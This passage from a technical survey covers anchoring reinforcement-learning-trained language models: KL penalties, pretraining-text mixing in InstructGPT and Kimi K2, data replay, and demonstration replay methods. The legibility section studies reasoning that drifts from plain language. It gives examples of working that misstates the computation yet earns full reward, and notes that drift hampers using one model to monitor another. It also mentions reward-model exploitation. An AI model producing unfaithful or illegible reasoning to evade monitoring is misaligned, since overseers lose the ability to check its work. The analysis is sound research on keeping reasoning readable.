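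A KL penalty with a fixed reference would restore a bound on the policy's drift from human language, at least at the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, the closed-form optimal policy never reduces a response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so its drift can exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β nats. Setting β to zero removes this bound, and resetting the reference T times raises it to T/β. The bound is loose even without resets, since β = 0.05 allows 20 nats per response.

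Sullivan and Koller prove that drift in supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit. If a model's loss on a fixed dataset never rises above its starting value, the model can't give vanishingly small probabilities to the kind of text in that dataset. The proof assumes that the source of the data could produce anything a person might write. The limit could be enormous, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model will be easy to read.

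### Legibility after training on school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller's arithmetic experiment tested whether drift happens in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, each five times with DAPO and five times with SFT. Three small chat models tried to guess the trained models' answers after seeing between 0% and 90% of the working, but never the question. A guess counted as successful if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

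The legibility figures below are the area under the curve of the difference between the two methods. A negative number means the working was harder to follow after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after SFT | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
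| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last column matters because a less accurate model might simply reason less clearly, but the pattern held among versions with similar accuracy. Before training, Qwen's first answer was already right in 41% of the cases where it went on to write further questions and answers, compared with 6% for Llama and 2% for Gemma. This fits the idea that drift accompanies new behaviour.

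A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning answered a question about the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount. It began, "The total cost of the dog is $100," but then calculated the right price, $70, and so would have earned full reward. Another response contained the equation "2 - 25 = 23" but reached the correct answer, 23. These errors are mild, but a reader who took the working literally would misunderstand what the model had calculated.

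Separate training runs also drifted in different directions. Llama and Gemma copies trained the same way from different random seeds interpreted one another's reasoning less well after reinforcement learning than after SFT, which makes it harder to use one model to monitor a sibling's reasoning. Qwen copies interpreted one another's reasoning better after reinforcement learning.

Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with SFT and never varied a KL penalty, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing one. SFT also had the advantage of training on clear, written-out solutions. The measure is indirect too, because a response that leaves its last calculation until the end would score lower than an equally plain one that does it early. The drift in these small models is also far milder than in some reasoning from frontier models, such as a passage Sullivan and Koller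 reproduce from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions."

### The price of readable reasoning

Sullivan and Koller's other theorem, that bounding drift from the reference model also bounds reward, has not been tested experimentally and does not give the rate at which reward changes with drift. It is consistent with a loss of either 0.1 or 30 percentage points of accuracy from keeping the model's reasoning readable.

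The divergence in the theorem also includes changes that don't affect readability. Suppose people and the reference model both answer a question correctly half the time, in the same words. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is almost always right, and its divergence from human language is 4.3 nats. This divergence comes entirely from making wrong answers rarer, and the correct solutions read exactly as before.

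Sullivan and Koller respond that on problems people can't solve, a model must either write something unlike human reasoning or attach right answers to wrong reasoning. But human reasoning also changes, and a new proof can be unlike anything anyone has written and still be in clear English.

DeepSeek's experience with language mixing in R1-Zero is more direct evidence of a drawback. To reduce the mixing, DeepSeek used a language-consistency reward that favours working in a single language, which improved readability but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller give no figure for the loss, and they question whether mixing languages is really drift, since bilingual people do it too.

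A reward like this addresses only the drift that its designers thought to measure. The sentence about the cost of the dog, for example, is entirely in English and would have received the full reward for consistency. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including ones that nobody anticipated, but it also discourages the useful ones.

Some illegible text seems to help models reach their answers. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that removing the illegible parts of frontier models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. This shows that the finished models relied on those passages, but a model trained under tighter constraints might have learned to do the same work in plain words.

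Data anchors can also limit drift without a reference model. Sullivan and Koller's proof for supervised fine-tuning requires only that the loss on a fixed dataset stay at or below its starting value, whatever else the model is learning. If developers mixed human-written text into reinforcement learning and kept the loss on the source of that text from rising, the same finite limit on drift would apply.

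## Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

In 2022, OpenAI mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning when it trained InstructGPT, the series of instruction-following models that led to ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted to stop the models from losing abilities they had learned in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method, called PPO-ptx.

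OpenAI built InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, training a reward model on the contractors' rankings of model outputs, and then running PPO with a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model. In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. But when the KL penalty was the only constraint on PPO, the models got worse at several things GPT-3 could already do, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

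Ouyang and colleagues use the term *alignment tax* for this kind of loss, which results from making a model behave as its users intend. They worried that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

### One PPO-ptx update

PPO-ptx adds a term for pretraining text to the usual penalised reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

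Here P is the collection of reinforcement learning prompts, D is the distribution of pretraining text, and z is a passage from D. The KL coefficient β is 0.02 and the pretraining coefficient γ is 27.8. The last term grows when the policy gives pretraining text a higher probability, so maximizing it is ordinary next-token training, continued during reinforcement learning.

One update works like this:

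1. The program draws 512 prompts, and the policy writes a response to each.
2. The reward model scores the responses. The program subtracts 0.02 times each response's log-ratio, so a response with a log-ratio of 10 nats loses 0.2 points.
3. The program splits the batch into eight minibatches of 64 responses and computes the PPO gradient for one of them.
4. It draws eight pretraining passages for every response, or 512 for the minibatch, computes the gradient of their log probability, and multiplies it by 27.8.
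5. It adds both gradients into the same buffer, and the optimiser changes the weights once, using the sum.

The program repeats steps 3 to 5 for the other minibatches, then draws new prompts. A full run covers about 256,000 responses and therefore about 2 million pretraining passages. Every weight update here reflects both reinforcement learning and supervised learning, whereas Lewis and colleagues alternated between the two when training their negotiating agents.

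Like β, γ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. The optimiser, Adam, also roughly cancels out the overall size of the gradient, so γ mainly sets the balance between the two parts. With a high γ, most of each update trains the model to predict web text.

### The added term is a forward KL

The average log probability that the policy gives to pretraining text splits into two pieces:

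$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\ln D(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\ln\frac{D(z)}{\pi(z)}\right] = -H(D) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\pi)$$

H(D), the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows its distribution exactly. It doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the PPO-ptx objective is the same as maximising the reward minus β times a reverse KL toward the supervised model, minus γ times a forward KL from the pretraining text.

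For example, suppose people continue a phrase with one word 70% of the time and another word 30% of the time, while the policy gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The policy's average loss is 0.76 nats. Of this, 0.61 nats is the entropy of people's choices, which no model could remove, and the remaining 0.15 is the forward KL. If reinforcement learning lowers the second word's probability to 0.01, the forward KL rises to 0.78.

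The forward KL also still has a large gradient when the policy has nearly stopped doing something. In the earlier example of a model that learned to decline almost every question, the gradient of the reverse KL had shrunk to 0.007 by the time the model answered 0.1% of the time. With a dataset in which people answer half the time as the anchor, the gradient of the forward KL at that point would have been 0.499. The examples come from the dataset, so training can make answers more likely even if the policy produces none itself.

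The pretraining term doesn't need a reference model in memory, since computing it only requires running the policy on the text. However, InstructGPT's PPO-ptx also keeps the KL penalty, so it still needs a reference model.

### How much of the loss it repaired

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading comprehension tests, and DROP also requires some counting and arithmetic. Their scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation. All three scales run from 0 to 100. The prompt includes worked examples in the few-shot tests but not in the zero-shot test.

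| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered all the performance PPO had lost on few-shot SQuADv2 and about three quarters of what it had lost on few-shot DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, PPO-ptx scored 82.0%, compared with 79.1% for the original GPT-3.

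Zero-shot DROP hardly recovered at all, with PPO-ptx regaining only 15% of the loss. Reinforcement learning probably wasn't the main cause there, because the model with only supervised fine-tuning had already fallen to 15.79. (The comparison is indirect. The PPO runs started from a separate fine-tuned model, which trained on the contractors' answers for two passes instead of 16 and had 10% pretraining text mixed in.)

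The model with only supervised fine-tuning did as well as GPT-3 on DROP when the prompt included examples, so it evidently still had the ability. It probably did worse without examples because it had learned to answer in full sentences. The overlap score penalises every extra word, and a few examples in the prompt would show the model that a short answer is wanted. If so, part of the measured "forgetting" is a change of style, which more web text wouldn't necessarily reverse.

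The smaller models show the same weakness. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.66, PPO scored 47.42, and PPO-ptx scored 47.23. With examples in the prompt, the same PPO-ptx model scored 63.78 and GPT-3 scored 62.33. Training on web pages may help more with this format because a prompt with several worked examples somewhat resembles a web page with a repeated pattern.

PPO-ptx restored most of the lost abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that the pretraining text made no large difference to how much the contractors liked the answers, which was what the company had trained the model to improve.

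### Why a stronger KL penalty didn't do the same

An obvious alternative is to drop the pretraining text and raise β, which would hold the policy closer to a model that still has the lost abilities. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and compared it with a sweep of γ:

| Change | DROP and SQuADv2 | Reward on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raise γ to 20 or more | Losses recovered | Falls somewhat |
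| No pretraining text, raise β up to 2.0 | Losses remain | Falls significantly at the largest values |

A β of 2.0 is 100 times the default. The researchers used the original pretrained GPT-3 as the reference model in this sweep, so the penalty's failure can't be explained by the reference model having already forgotten the abilities in question.

It most likely failed because the program computes the KL penalty only on the policy's own answers to the reinforcement learning prompts, which were written by customers of OpenAI's API. About 46% of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text such as stories or advertisements, and only 2.6% asked a question about a supplied passage. At least 96% were in English.

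If the policy diverged from the reference by 10 nats on the passage questions and not at all elsewhere, the average divergence would be 0.26 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty would reduce the reward by about 0.005 points. If a kind of task never appears among the prompts, its measured divergence is zero, so its penalty would remain zero even if multiplied by 100.

This matters because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes its stories more appealing can also change how it translates French, and neither the reward nor the penalty measures that change. The loss on pretraining text reflects it, at least roughly, because the web contains French passages, translations, and questions with answers.

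The two anchors also use opposite directions of KL, so these experiments don't separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the text. One way to separate them would be to keep the penalty toward GPT-3 but measure it on web passages.

Some of the damage came before reinforcement learning. The 1.3-billion-parameter model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 46.62 on few-shot SQuADv2, compared with 58.86 for GPT-3. To repair such losses, an anchor has to reteach the lost ability. Training on pretraining text does this directly, but a KL penalty toward GPT-3 can do it only where the policy's answers to the training prompts happen to use that ability.

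### Why InstructGPT still needed the penalty

Pretraining text doesn't replace the KL penalty. With the text mixed in, Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, β, and asked people to rate the answers. The ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

This makes sense because the two anchors apply to different text. A policy can tell a customer's request from a web page, so it can predict web pages as well as ever and still write answers that exploit the reward model. The pretraining term isn't computed on those answers, so it does little to discourage reward over-optimisation directly. The reference-model penalty is computed on them and does discourage it directly.

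Sullivan and Koller's bound on language drift has the same limitation. Applying the bound to web text doesn't guarantee that the policy's reasoning on mathematics problems will be readable, because a model can learn to write one way for web pages and another for prompts. To make the bound cover mathematical reasoning, a developer would have to replay human solutions in the format the model uses for its own.

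Mixing in pretraining text also made training more stable and less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models at a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

### Training time and longer runs

Pretraining text needs no labelling, but processing it takes compute. Ouyang and colleagues kept γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, fixed and varied the number of pretraining passages per response. In this setup, adding passages makes the estimate of the pretraining gradient less noisy without giving the text more weight.

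| Passages per response | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | The loss on pretraining text often rose during training |
| 8 | Training took twice as long as without the text |
| 32 | Better human ratings in early tests, but training took several times longer |

They settled on 8 passages. With 4, the loss rose, which can break the condition for Sullivan and Koller's bound. A developer who relied on the bound would therefore have to monitor the loss and perhaps add more text.

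Mixing in pretraining text took little compute compared with pretraining itself. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. If compute doubled along with training time, the pretraining text added about 30 petaflop/s-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The same doubling would matter much more today for a developer that uses a large share of its compute for reinforcement learning. But long reasoning responses take far more compute to generate than these short answers did, so a given amount of pretraining text would increase the total by a smaller proportion.

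Higher values of γ lowered the reward on held-out prompts, and the value needed to repair the performance losses varied between tasks, but 27.8 worked at all three model sizes. Human ratings barely depended on the exact value, so some of the lost reward may have been for qualities people didn't care about.

Longer runs gave a more worrying result for self-training. The researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the usual pretraining mix for 512,000 responses instead of 256,000, using three random seeds. On DROP and SQuADv2, the model started above GPT-3, then fell slightly below it. The decline was small, but the mix had only slowed the drift, and current reasoning models go through far more reinforcement learning than InstructGPT did.

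### Web text brings back human mistakes

The forward KL pulls the policy toward everything people write, including things the developers don't want. Ouyang and colleagues warn that PPO-ptx may make undesirable behaviour more likely if the pretraining data contains it, and suggest filtering toxic text from that data.

Their toxicity scores only weakly support this worry. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of each output from 0 to 1. When the prompt had no special instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model averaged 0.228 with PPO and 0.234 with PPO-ptx. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it averaged 0.205 and 0.196. The clearest increase came when the 6-billion-parameter model was asked to be as offensive as possible, with toxicity rising from 0.38 with PPO to 0.51 with PPO-ptx. On that same prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model's toxicity fell from 0.43 to 0.40.

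There is more evidence of a cost in truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. These are the shares of answers that an automatic judge rated true:

| Model and prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, example questions | 31% | 55% | 30% |
| 175 billion parameters, example questions | 28% | 76% | 71% |
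| 175 billion parameters, examples and an instruction to avoid myths | 44% | 94% | 61% |

A natural explanation is that web pages repeat the myths, so training on them teaches the myths again. However, in their acknowledgements, the researchers thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the PPO models' gains. Part of the gap between PPO and PPO-ptx could therefore come from automatic scores that were too high for PPO.

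Human ratings suggest that mixing in pretraining text makes at least the smallest model less likely to give truthful and informative answers. Raters found that the InstructGPT models generally gave such answers somewhat more often than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

Pretraining text is a good corrective if reinforcement learning was accidentally damaging reading comprehension, but it works against reinforcement learning that was teaching the model to stop repeating popular errors. Changing γ strengthens or weakens both effects together, but a developer can keep the first and reduce the second by choosing text with fewer of those errors.

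### The PTX loss in Kimi K2

According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI added what it calls a PTX loss to the reinforcement learning of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The company computed this loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples. The loss was meant to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and to reduce overfitting to the limited set of tasks in reinforcement learning.

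The Kimi K2 report credits the PTX loss with substantially better generalisation across domains. It doesn't give the loss's weight or compare the model with one trained without it, so the claim is the developers' judgement rather than a measured effect. The report describes the PTX samples as hand-selected but doesn't say who or what wrote them. Some may be model-written, since much of Kimi K2's supervised fine-tuning data came from earlier models.

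The loss has a larger job in Kimi K2 than it had in InstructGPT, because Kimi K2 had no fixed reference model. For each response, training minimises

$$\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, τ is a positive constant, and π_old is the policy from the previous iteration. The square is zero when the update has multiplied the response's probability by exp((r − r̄)/τ). This has nearly the same form as the optimum under an ordinary KL penalty, with τ in place of β and the previous policy as the reference.

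*Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes something like a reference model that resets at every iteration. That may be why Lambert counts Kimi K2 among models trained without a KL penalty, while Ackermann and colleagues count it among those trained with one. A reference that keeps resetting doesn't limit total drift, so the PTX loss is the only part of the objective that ties the policy to anything fixed.

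Kimi K2's training was also partly self-training in the strict sense, because the model acted as its own critic on creative writing and other tasks with no checkable answer. It compared pairs of its own responses using written criteria, and those comparisons supplied the reward. Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that do have checkable answers, which helps ground its judgments. The PTX loss anchors the text that the model writes.

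Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives a reinforcement learning objective with no PTX term. The objective still penalizes the squared log-ratio between the policy and its previous version.

The developers of Kimi K2.5 also observed the opposite of forgetting. They used reinforcement learning on tasks that required looking at images, such as counting objects and reading charts, and tested the model on text before and after:

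| Text benchmark | Before training on images | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

They suggest that training on images made the model more confident on text questions that require similar skills, such as counting or extracting structured information. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning in one area needn't damage another, but weaker evidence that the model forgot nothing. All three benchmarks test question answering, which is close to what reinforcement learning rewards, so they wouldn't detect a loss in translation or prose style.

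Kimi K2.5's full training also covered knowledge, reasoning, programming and tool use, with both text and images. A broader set of prompts leaves fewer abilities untrained, so a model trained this widely may need pretraining text less than InstructGPT did. But without a run that differs only in the PTX loss, nobody outside the company can tell whether dropping it made the model worse.

### Replay can improve the new task

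Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying old data can improve performance on the new task. Replay is usually justified as a way to protect old abilities, even if the model does somewhat worse on the new task. The paper's experiments use supervised training, not reinforcement learning.

The models had 150 million parameters and were trained on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from a target domain and the rest from general web text. The standard approach puts all the web text first and all the target data last. The alternative holds back some of the web text and mixes it with the target data at the end. Both approaches used the same amount of training, so extra compute can't explain any difference.

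They expressed the gains as how much more target data the standard approach would need to reach the same loss on unseen target text.

| Target domain | Gain in data efficiency from replay |
|---|---|
| Following instructions (Flan) | 1.87× |
| Mathematics (FineMath) | 1.49× |
| Programming (StarCoder) | 1.09× |

With replay, 4 million tokens of instruction data worked about as well as 7.5 million without it. Replay still helped when Kotha and Liang used a better learning-rate schedule that ran through both stages, with gains of 1.53× to 2.06×. It helped most when the model had not already been trained on the target data. When they moved three quarters of the programming data into the first stage, replay no longer helped, and too much of it could do harm.

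They then tried replay on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, so they replayed similar public datasets. When the model was learning to navigate websites from human demonstrations, mixing in general instruction-following data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%. This worked better than mixing in demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset, even though those were closer to the task. When the model was learning Basque from 200 million tokens, mixing in general web text raised accuracy on a reasoning test by up to 2%.

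Replay also lengthens training here. If a fraction ρ of the training steps uses replayed data and the amount of target data stays the same, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so ρ = 1/2 doubles the number of steps. Kotha and Liang consider this acceptable for fine-tuning, where data usually runs out before compute does.

Replaying pretraining text may help for two reasons. The abrupt switch to new data makes training unstable for a few steps, and replay slightly reduces this instability. A model can also overfit to a small dataset, learning its accidental features along with the useful ones, and mixing in general text seems to counteract this.

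It isn't clear how far either explanation applies to reinforcement learning. A policy keeps generating new responses, so it doesn't run out of data the way a model trained on 4 million tokens does. But its prompts are limited. InstructGPT was trained on each of its 31,000 prompts about eight times, and Moonshot gave overfitting to a narrow set of tasks as one reason for using a PTX loss.

InstructGPT's results are less favourable to mixing, since giving pretraining text more weight lowered the reward, which measured performance on the new task. But that reward came from a learned model that the policy could exploit, and human ratings hardly changed. A fairer test would base the reward on known correct answers, run reinforcement learning with and without pretraining text, and compare accuracy on new problems.

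The Llama experiments suggest that a replay mix can work without the exact data the model was pretrained on, so people training an open-weight model could use replay even if its pretraining data is secret. Some methods go further and have the model generate its own replay text.

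## Replaying human demonstrations during reinforcement learning

Pretraining text helps preserve a model's general abilities, but it rarely shows how a person would do the task being rewarded. A demonstration pairs a prompt, or a situation in a game, with what a person wrote or did in response. Developers can store demonstrations in a buffer and keep training on them throughout reinforcement learning, which anchors the policy to how people do the task.

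### A permanent buffer of human play

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced an influential early design in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. They had a person play each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times. This produced 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game, each recording the screen, the player's action, the reward and the next screen. Their agent learns to estimate the future reward each action will bring, called its Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

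Training starts with 750,000 updates on the human steps alone. The agent then plays on its own and adds its steps to the buffer. Once the buffer is full, new steps overwrite the agent's oldest ones, but never the human ones.

The program draws each step with a probability proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.4, where δ is the error in the agent's latest prediction for that step. The constant ε is 1 for human steps and 0.001 for the agent's own. A human step comes up 2.6 times as often as one of the agent's if both errors are 0.1, and 16 times as often if both are zero. In the hardest games, such as Pitfall, the share of human steps grew during training.

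The usual Q-learning losses apply to every step, and human steps also get a supervised loss:

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the person's action, and the margin ℓ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the person's action has a Q-value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.5, the loss is 1.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the alternative drops to 1.2. The next-token loss used for text reaches zero only when the demonstrated answer has a probability of 1.

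The agent outscored a similar learner trained without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and that learner took 83 million steps on average to catch up. Hester and colleagues also tested an older method that kept the human demonstrations permanently but had no supervised loss. It did clearly worse than their agent in both games they tried, so storing demonstrations isn't enough by itself.

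The demonstration buffer was meant to speed up learning, but it can also reduce drift. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses it with a reward learned from people's preferences, again keeping every expert step and applying the margin loss only to those steps.

### Three ways to use a demonstration

With a language model, the simplest approach is to add a separate SFT loss:

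$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

The coefficient μ sets the weight given to the demonstrations. Setting it to 1 and later switching it to 0 gives the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

A demonstration can also go into the reinforcement learning batch as if the policy had written it. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LUFFY, a method that has the policy write seven solutions to each problem and adds one stored solution to the group. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If the stored solution is correct and the policy's seven all fail, the stored solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and the others get −0.125. If four of the seven succeed, the stored solution gets +0.375. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the demonstration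 has no effect.

The demonstration therefore has the most influence where the policy fails most often. This also makes it a weak anchor, because the policy's wording can drift on problems it always solves, where the stored solution has no influence.

Reinforcement learning assumes that the policy wrote its own samples. The standard correction for outside text is an importance weight, which is the policy's probability for each token divided by the probability under whoever wrote it. The denominator is unknown for a human writer. It is awkward to compute even for text from another model, since the two models may split text into different tokens. LUFFY sets the denominator to 1.

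The remaining option is to give the policy the start of a demonstration and have it write the rest. Reinforcement learning is then applied to the completion, which is on-policy and needs no such correction. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that this method reached the same reward twice as fast as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and ended with three times the reward. Its prefixes came from successful attempts by the base model, not from people. The policy gets no prefix in ordinary use, so the method depends on whether skills learned by finishing solutions carry over to starting them.

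### What happens when the policy finds a human answer unlikely

Suppose a human-written solution contains a token to which the policy gives probability p. The table shows how strongly each method increases that token's probability, measured as the gradient with respect to the token's logit (the score the model converts into a probability). The importance-weighted rows assume an advantage of 1.

| Method | p = 0.001 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
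|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT loss | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Importance weight, writer's probability set to 1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| LUFFY's reshaped weight | 0.010 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| SFT loss weighted by p(1 − p) | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Prefix, with no training on the supplied tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SFT loss produces the largest updates on the tokens to which the policy assigns the lowest probability. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *TMS* that even when the policy favors a correct answer in different words, the loss still moves it toward the stored wording, and that such large updates can interfere with unrelated abilities.

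With the plain importance weight, the gradient is p(1 − p), so it is close to zero for tokens to which the policy gives low probability. Training then mostly reinforces the parts of the demonstration that were already likely under the policy. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) observed that the policy's entropy rose sharply when they mixed in demonstrations without the weight. With the weight, entropy collapsed faster than in reinforcement learning alone, leaving the policy overconfident.

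LUFFY replaces the weight p with p/(p + 0.1), which makes the gradient up to ten times stronger on tokens the policy considers very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the SFT loss by p(1 − p), so the policy learns mainly from tokens it is unsure about. With either change, the gradient on a token with a probability of 0.001 is still at least 100 times weaker than under plain SFT.

A small update may be better when a demonstration was always unlike the policy's own writing. It is a drawback for anchoring, though, because an importance-weighted demonstration does little to restore a way of writing that reinforcement learning has nearly eliminated.

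### Mixing demonstrations into reasoning training

LUFFY and two other prominent methods, SRFT and CHORD, use solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Their results therefore show how well each way of mixing works, but not what human writing contributes. The three methods are also meant to take the policy beyond its starting abilities, which is almost the opposite of holding it near its starting point.

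Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems, after discarding R1 solutions that were wrong or too long. They used no KL penalty. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, and the other column averages three tests of science and general reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5 | 57.3 | |
| SFT only | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
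| Reinforcement learning with an SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 | 1,064 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 616 |

Adding an SFT loss made reinforcement learning worse in both columns. It also slowed training, because the policy copied R1's long style and its samples took longer to generate. LUFFY did better on mathematics, though in other subjects it was only half a point above reinforcement learning alone. Without LUFFY's reshaped weight, the policy improved quickly but then levelled off at about the same score as ordinary reinforcement learning.

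Demonstrations helped most clearly with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a hard set of problems, its reward fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning because it hardly ever produced a correct answer. With LUFFY, the reward rose steadily.

*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses each R1 solution twice, in an SFT loss and as a sample in the reinforcement learning batch. The SFT loss has a weight of 0.5e^(−H), where H is the policy's entropy, so it counts for less when the policy is uncertain. The policy's own correct solutions have a weight of 0.1e^H, so they count for more. At H = 0.2 the two weights are 0.41 and 0.12, and at H = 1 they are 0.18 and 0.27.

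In Fu and colleagues' ablation, SRFT averaged 59.1 on five mathematics benchmarks. Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered this to 55.1, and fixing the other weight at 1 lowered it to 56.2. They credit SRFT's higher score to adjusting the weights by entropy. But the SFT weight never exceeds 0.5 in the full method, so fixing it at 1 also at least doubles it. A fairer comparison would have fixed it close to its usual value.

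Adding a KL penalty to SFT on the same solutions lowered the average from 54.3 to 38.2. Penalizing drift from a reference model and training on demonstrations can evidently work against each other when the demonstrations are unlike anything the reference model would write.

CHORD, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the separate SFT loss, weighted by μ. One version lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, while the other keeps it at 0.1 and weights each token by p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability under the model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 R1 solutions and used 20,000 other problems for reinforcement learning. They tested it on AMC, a mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro, which covers general academic reasoning.

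| Training | AMC | MMLU-Pro | Average solution length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 24.7 | 659 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| Best SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| CHORD, falling μ | 60.8 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, so the version with a falling μ matched their length almost exactly. With token weights, the policy kept more of its own style and scored higher on both tests. Without token weights, constant values of μ did worse than the falling schedule, and even 0.02 gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone. This is discouraging for the simplest kind of permanent anchor, although demonstrations closer to the policy's own style might conflict with it less. When Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model that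 wrote more like the policy, the methods that rely most on imitation could gain more.

### A dispute over the baselines

These comparisons may overstate the advantage of the mixed methods. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces weak SFT baselines in several papers to bugs in the training software those papers shared. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning matched or beat the mixed methods' published scores on average. A version with 50 reinforcement learning iterations instead of 500 beat all the mixed methods on mathematics, using less compute.

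The published numbers already looked inconsistent. Yan et al. and Fu et al. both ran SFT on the same base model with nearly the same R1 solutions. On the five benchmarks they share, Yan et al.'s SFT model averages 48.4 and Fu et al.'s averages 54.3, which is close to LUFFY's 55.5. This gap of about six points between two versions of the same baseline is larger than most of the gains in dispute.

If the correction is right, demonstrations are still useful, but high math scores don't require mixing them into reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence about drift, because benchmark accuracy doesn't measure whether continued replay keeps a policy's writing closer to its demonstrations.

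### A likelihood term in preference training

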